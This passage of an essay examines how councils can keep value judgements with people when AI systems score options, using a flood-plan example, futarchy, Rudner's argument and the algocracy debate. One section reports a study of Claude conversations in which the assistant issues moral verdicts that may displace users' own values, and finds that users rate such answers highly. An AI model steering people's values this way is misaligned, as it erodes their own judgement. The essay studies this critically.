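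Some researchers would rather use AI to help people deliberate for themselves. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want it to make deliberation easier without replacing human choice with a machine's judgement. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that uses AI personas to teach people how to find consensus. Low and Duys agree that people sharpen their views by arguing and that sending an agent instead could weaken this skill, but they want agents only where bringing people together costs too much.

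That reply is good as long as agents don't replace people who would otherwise have taken part. Fulay, Demir and colleagues think shareholder voting is a good place to test this, because few small investors vote now. Agents that explained their votes might get more investors interested, or might give them a reason to stop paying attention. A fund could find out by offering agents to a random half of its investors and counting how many in each half vote themselves.

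## Whether values can be kept with people when AI frames the options

People who speak and vote for themselves still usually choose among options that someone else has prepared. When an AI system prepares the options, a common proposal for keeping people in charge is that people choose the ends and the system advises on the means. For example, a town decides how much it cares about money and fairness, and the system works out which flood defences would best serve those aims.

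Robin Hanson's *Futarchy*, which predates today's AI, gives the clearest version of this proposal. It describes a form of government in which people would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which might start from GDP and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Speculators would then bet on how high the measure would be if a proposed policy passed and if it failed. The policy would become law if the market prices clearly implied higher welfare with it than without it. The market would cancel the bets on whichever case didn't happen.

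Hanson thinks governments often adopt bad policies that knowledgeable people could have warned them about. A betting market pays such people to speak up, and those who wrongly think they are experts lose money until they stop betting. He notes that betting markets have predicted US elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he says democracy has one system for combining values and another for combining information, and that he wants to replace only the second. A forecasting AI could replace the market in this scheme.

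No country has tried futarchy, but a council that uses software to score its options relies on a similar division.

### Two flood plans

Suppose a council has to choose between two flood plans. An AI system scores each plan out of 10 for the money it saves and for how well it protects the poorest district, and a weighted average of the two scores gives its overall score.

| | Savings | Protecting the poorest district | Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with equal weights |
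|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Plan Y | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Choosing the weights is the value judgement, because no forecast of the river can show how much saving money matters compared with protecting poor residents. If a software supplier quietly sets the weights at 0.7 and 0.3, it has largely chosen plan X. The council should set them itself, in public.

It can do this without agreeing on exact numbers. If *w* is the weight on savings, plan X wins when:

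9w + 4(1 − w) > 6w + 8(1 − w), or w > 4/7 ≈ 0.57

A councillor who would set the weight at 0.6 and one who would set it at 0.9 both favour X. The system can help by reporting the weight at which the favoured option changes, so that the council debates whether the weight should be above or below that point.

Councillors who set the weights after seeing the totals can pick whichever weights justify the plan they already like. But people often discover what they value by seeing what they would have to give up, and someone who liked a weight of 0.7 in the abstract may change their mind on learning which streets would flood. A reasonable compromise is for the council to set the weights before seeing the totals, and to publish its reasons if it changes them later.

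### Value judgements inside the technical work

The main objection to the division is that the system's part of the work also involves values. Suppose the council chooses equal weights, which should favour plan Y. The system has given one point for every €10 million saved, so X scores 9 for saving €90 million and Y scores 6 for saving €60 million. It could equally have given 0 points to the worst plan on its list, which saves €50 million, and 10 to a plan that saves €100 million. X would then score 8 on savings and Y would score 2. X would now win by 6 to 5, although the weights, the forecasts and both plans are the same.

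The choice of categories can have the same effect. If "savings" means flood damage avoided at market prices, protecting one €800,000 house counts as much as protecting eight €100,000 homes, so the savings column favours rich districts before anyone has considered fairness. Ji describes similar translations elsewhere, in which need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score before anyone makes the final decision. A patient who can't get to a clinic costs the health service little, so a system that predicts need from cost will rate that patient as healthy.

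The system may also leave out an option. With equal weights, a plan Z that scored 7 on savings and 8 on protection would beat both X and Y. If the system discarded Z early, perhaps because it would take two years longer to build, the council could choose its weights carefully and still miss the plan it would have liked best.

Judgements about acceptable error are harder to spot. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid making them. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. Most people would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

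A flood warning works the same way. If the chance of a flood is *p*, evacuating makes sense when:

p × harm from staying during a flood > (1 − p) × cost of a needless evacuation

If staying through a disaster is 19 times as bad as evacuating for nothing, the town should evacuate whenever the chance of disaster is above 5%. If staying is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. A system that displays "evacuate" at 20% therefore relies on a judgement about how to weigh danger against disruption, even if its developers thought they were only choosing a setting.

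One reply is that the system should report the probability and let people choose the threshold. Rudner answered that anyone who states a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is right, which also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. This answer is weaker than his original argument, because a forecaster can give a range and let people apply their own threshold to it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, largely on practical grounds. Practical limits matter here because a council with 40 forecasts and one evening to read them needs somebody to decide what to leave out.

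Other philosophers have applied the argument to AI. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that developers of tools that predict reoffending have to make trade-offs that reflect values. For example, lowering the score at which a tool flags someone will flag more future offenders, but also more people who would not have reoffended. Governments face a similar choice when they decide whether a tool is good enough to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers a contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which the models scored poorly. A government that wrongly concluded that such outcomes are unpredictable might help people less effectively, while one that wrongly concluded that they are predictable might waste public money and harm the people it meant to help.

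The objection also applies to Hanson's scheme, since someone has to decide how big a difference in the market counts as "clearly" favouring a policy. Representatives would also have to choose what to maximise, and Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that there is no established science for making that choice.

The objection shows that people need to control more than the weights, but not that they must make every technical choice. Rudner concluded that scientists should be precise about the value judgements they make, and a council can ask its staff for the same precision. The staff could rerun the analysis with each reasonable alternative and bring the council only the choices that change the winner. The savings scale would go to the council, but a rounding rule that moves each total by 0.1 would not. This method depends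 on someone thinking of the alternatives, and the analysts in the farming cooperative study often didn't ask about other options when an agent recommended one.

### Systems that people cannot follow

A list of value judgements is useful only if people can understand it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher worries that people will be increasingly unable to. By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part, even if humans still approve every decision. He argues that a public decision is legitimate (rightly binds people) only if they can participate in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when it leads to better decisions.

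Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software stores each item wherever there is space. This wastes less than grouping similar products, but workers can't find anything without directions from the software. They understand the system's purpose but can't follow what it does. Danaher thinks understanding the purpose isn't enough when a government uses force against people. If an algorithm selects someone for a tax audit, that person should be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the selection. Knowing only that the algorithm looks for tax evaders wouldn't let them do this.

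Danaher doubts that human review can solve the problem. Companies and governments keep many systems secret, machine-learning systems often can't explain their outputs, and each program depends on others. If only specialists can follow the result, power passes to them. But Danaher doesn't recommend dismantling these systems because, for example, they can catch more tax evasion and could be less biased than officials.

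Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity alone doesn't make a decision illegitimate. Volkov argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to them, and algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. This is a serious problem for Danaher's argument against government by software alone. It matters less for decision support, where a council still makes the decision and owes residents its reasons. If councillors can't explain why the system ranked plan X first, they can't give those reasons.

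### If the machine could predict the vote

Suppose the council's system is easy to understand and can predict exactly which weights residents would choose after a month of debate. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that the debate would still be worth holding. If an AI could predict an election with certainty, they write, announcing the winner still wouldn't replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They use the comparison to argue that people should keep choosing what science investigates, but it applies more directly to a council. A resident whose street floods under plan X has much more reason to accept the decision if they argued against it and lost than if the council only calculated that they would have lost.

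One difficulty is that real decisions often involve little deliberation. Heidari and Mohseni admit that scientists and funders already choose most research questions without much input from the people affected, and they answer that more people should take part. That is a good aim, but it doesn't settle what to do in the meantime. If tired councillors would otherwise decide without hearing from the poorest district, an accurate prediction of that district's views might serve its residents better than the councillors' own discussion.

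Heidari and Mohseni also accept that deliberation is demanding, and would reserve it for important choices while people keep control of the standards for routine ones. In exceptional emergencies, they would let AI take over research that people would normally do, provided people had agreed to this through a democratic process. A town could similarly debate the threshold for a flood evacuation in advance, then let the warning system apply it when a flood threatens.

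Epistemic democrats value democracy at least partly because it tends to produce good decisions. They can appeal to the Condorcet jury theorem, which extends the arithmetic of independent reviewers to a whole electorate. If each voter independently has a 51% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 is right about 98% of the time.

This is an impressive argument for letting many people decide, but it could also favour the machine. If a question has a right answer and a machine finds it 99% of the time, anyone who cares only about results should follow the machine. According to Danaher, the philosopher David Estlund rejects a similar argument for rule by experts because he thinks people must be able to understand the reasons for decisions that bind them. Danaher wants both good procedures and good results. Even a fair and respectful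 debate is hard to defend if it delays flood defences until people drown.

The disagreement matters most for questions of value. People can later check a forecast of how high the river will rise, so the council should normally use the best forecast. The question of whether poor residents deserve extra protection may also have a right answer, as an epistemic democrat can believe. But nobody has a record of past right answers to test a machine against, so there would be no evidence for a claim that it gets such questions right 99% of the time.

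### Value judgements in ordinary conversations

People can also hand over value judgements by asking an AI for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models screened and rated the conversations, so the researchers didn't have to read them.

Sharma and colleagues consider a value judgement distorted if it isn't true to the person's own values. In one of their examples, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might come under unnoticed pressure, while talking to an AI, to put economic needs above the environment, or the reverse. Anthropic gives the rates for the study's main measure, the potential for distortion, which arises when people delegate moral judgements to the AI. The study relied on this measure because transcripts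 seldom show what someone really values.

| Potential for distorted value judgements | What the user does | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | 1 in 70 conversations |
| Moderate | Regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

Together these make up about one in 50 conversations. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely argued with the answer.

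The study detected no case among the 1.5 million conversations in which someone's value judgement had actually become distorted. But it could detect distortion only if the user showed signs of it, such as regret, in the same conversation. It could therefore miss people who had adopted the AI's values without noticing, because they would have nothing to regret.

To find out how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Those with signs of actual distortion of value judgements, which did appear in this sample, got a thumbs up less often than average, partly because regret counted as one of those signs. The higher approval of conversations with potential for distortion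 suggests that a council can't find out whether an AI adviser has displaced its members' values by asking whether they liked the advice.

Developers can't count on ordinary training to discourage these answers either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement. The frequency of such answers did not change much when the highest-scoring ones were chosen.

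The exact rates are uncertain. The AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would be that close in every case except the severe ones. The researchers also acknowledge that delegating a judgement isn't always harmful. People have long asked friends and priests whether they were in the wrong, and some came away with a better understanding of their own values. Most of the conversations had nothing to do with public decisions, so the study can't show how often a committee would hand its judgement to an AI.

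### From the agenda to the appeal

Rules for keeping value judgments with people need to be checkable. Heidari and Mohseni point out that nobody can observe whether a researcher really chose a question that an AI had ranked first. They recommend that a named person answer for each choice, give reasons for it and have real authority to reject the AI's proposal. The recommendations were written for science and nobody has tested them as a whole, but they can be adapted to a collective decision such as the flood plan.

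| Stage | What AI may do | What people must do | Record that shows it | Status of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Group residents' concerns and suggest questions | Choose the question | Who chose it, why, and which questions they set aside | Proposed |
| Criteria | Show how weights and scales affect the result | Set the criteria, scales and weights | A dated public decision, with reasons for later changes | Proposed |
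| Evidence | Forecast floods and costs | Set the acceptable error and challenge the forecasts | Assumptions, error rates and members' first judgements | Partly tested |
| Options | Design and compare plans | Add plans and inspect rejected ones | Every plan considered, with reasons for each rejection | Proposed |
| Drafting | Write and revise the text | Criticise the drafts and choose one | Drafts, objections and a named member who can defend the text | Tested without real stakes |
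| Vote | Explain the plans and answer questions | Cast the votes | The votes and the reasons members gave | Partly tested |
| Appeal | Sort appeals and find documents | Hear each appeal, with power to change the decision | Waiting times, reasons and decisions changed | Required by some laws, effect on values untested |

At every stage, the people involved also need the competence, information, time, authority and freedom to disagree that make human involvement meaningful.

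The agenda can settle a value question before anyone debates it. If software sorts 3,000 complaints under "flood walls", the council may never discuss whether the town should stop building beside the river. A published list of the questions left off the agenda would let residents see whether theirs was dropped.

Experiments support having people decide before they see the system's advice. Heidari and Mohseni recommend a similar order for interpreting research results, but only as good practice, because outsiders can't check it. A council could make the order checkable by having members give the clerk their scores before anyone opens the system's ranking. Heidari and Mohseni also want papers to label AI findings that nobody can yet explain, and a council could do the same for its forecasts.

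Inspecting a sample of rejected plans would give some protection against a system that discards good ones. If the system rejected 40 plans, four of which the council would have wanted to consider, a random sample of ten would include at least one of those four about 70% of the time. Opponents of the leading plan could choose a few more to inspect, since they have the strongest motive to find a better alternative.

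The best-tested safeguard concerns drafting. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments criticised and ranked the AI's statements, although no policy depended on the result.

Pournaras and colleagues summarise research which found that fairer voting methods reduce the effect of biases in AI voting assistance. These methods, which the Swiss city of Aarau and several Polish cities have adopted, give more voters a winning project they support. They may reduce the effect of bias because, when more projects win, an AI that favours one of them does less harm to the rest. This evidence doesn't show what would happen when a council must choose a single flood plan.

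Appeals mostly correct mistakes about individuals. A resident can show that the system put their house in the wrong flood zone, but a successful appeal will not change the weights. The council therefore also needs a way to reopen the value judgements behind them, for instance when enough residents sign a petition. Its records should show whether it has ever changed the weights as a result.
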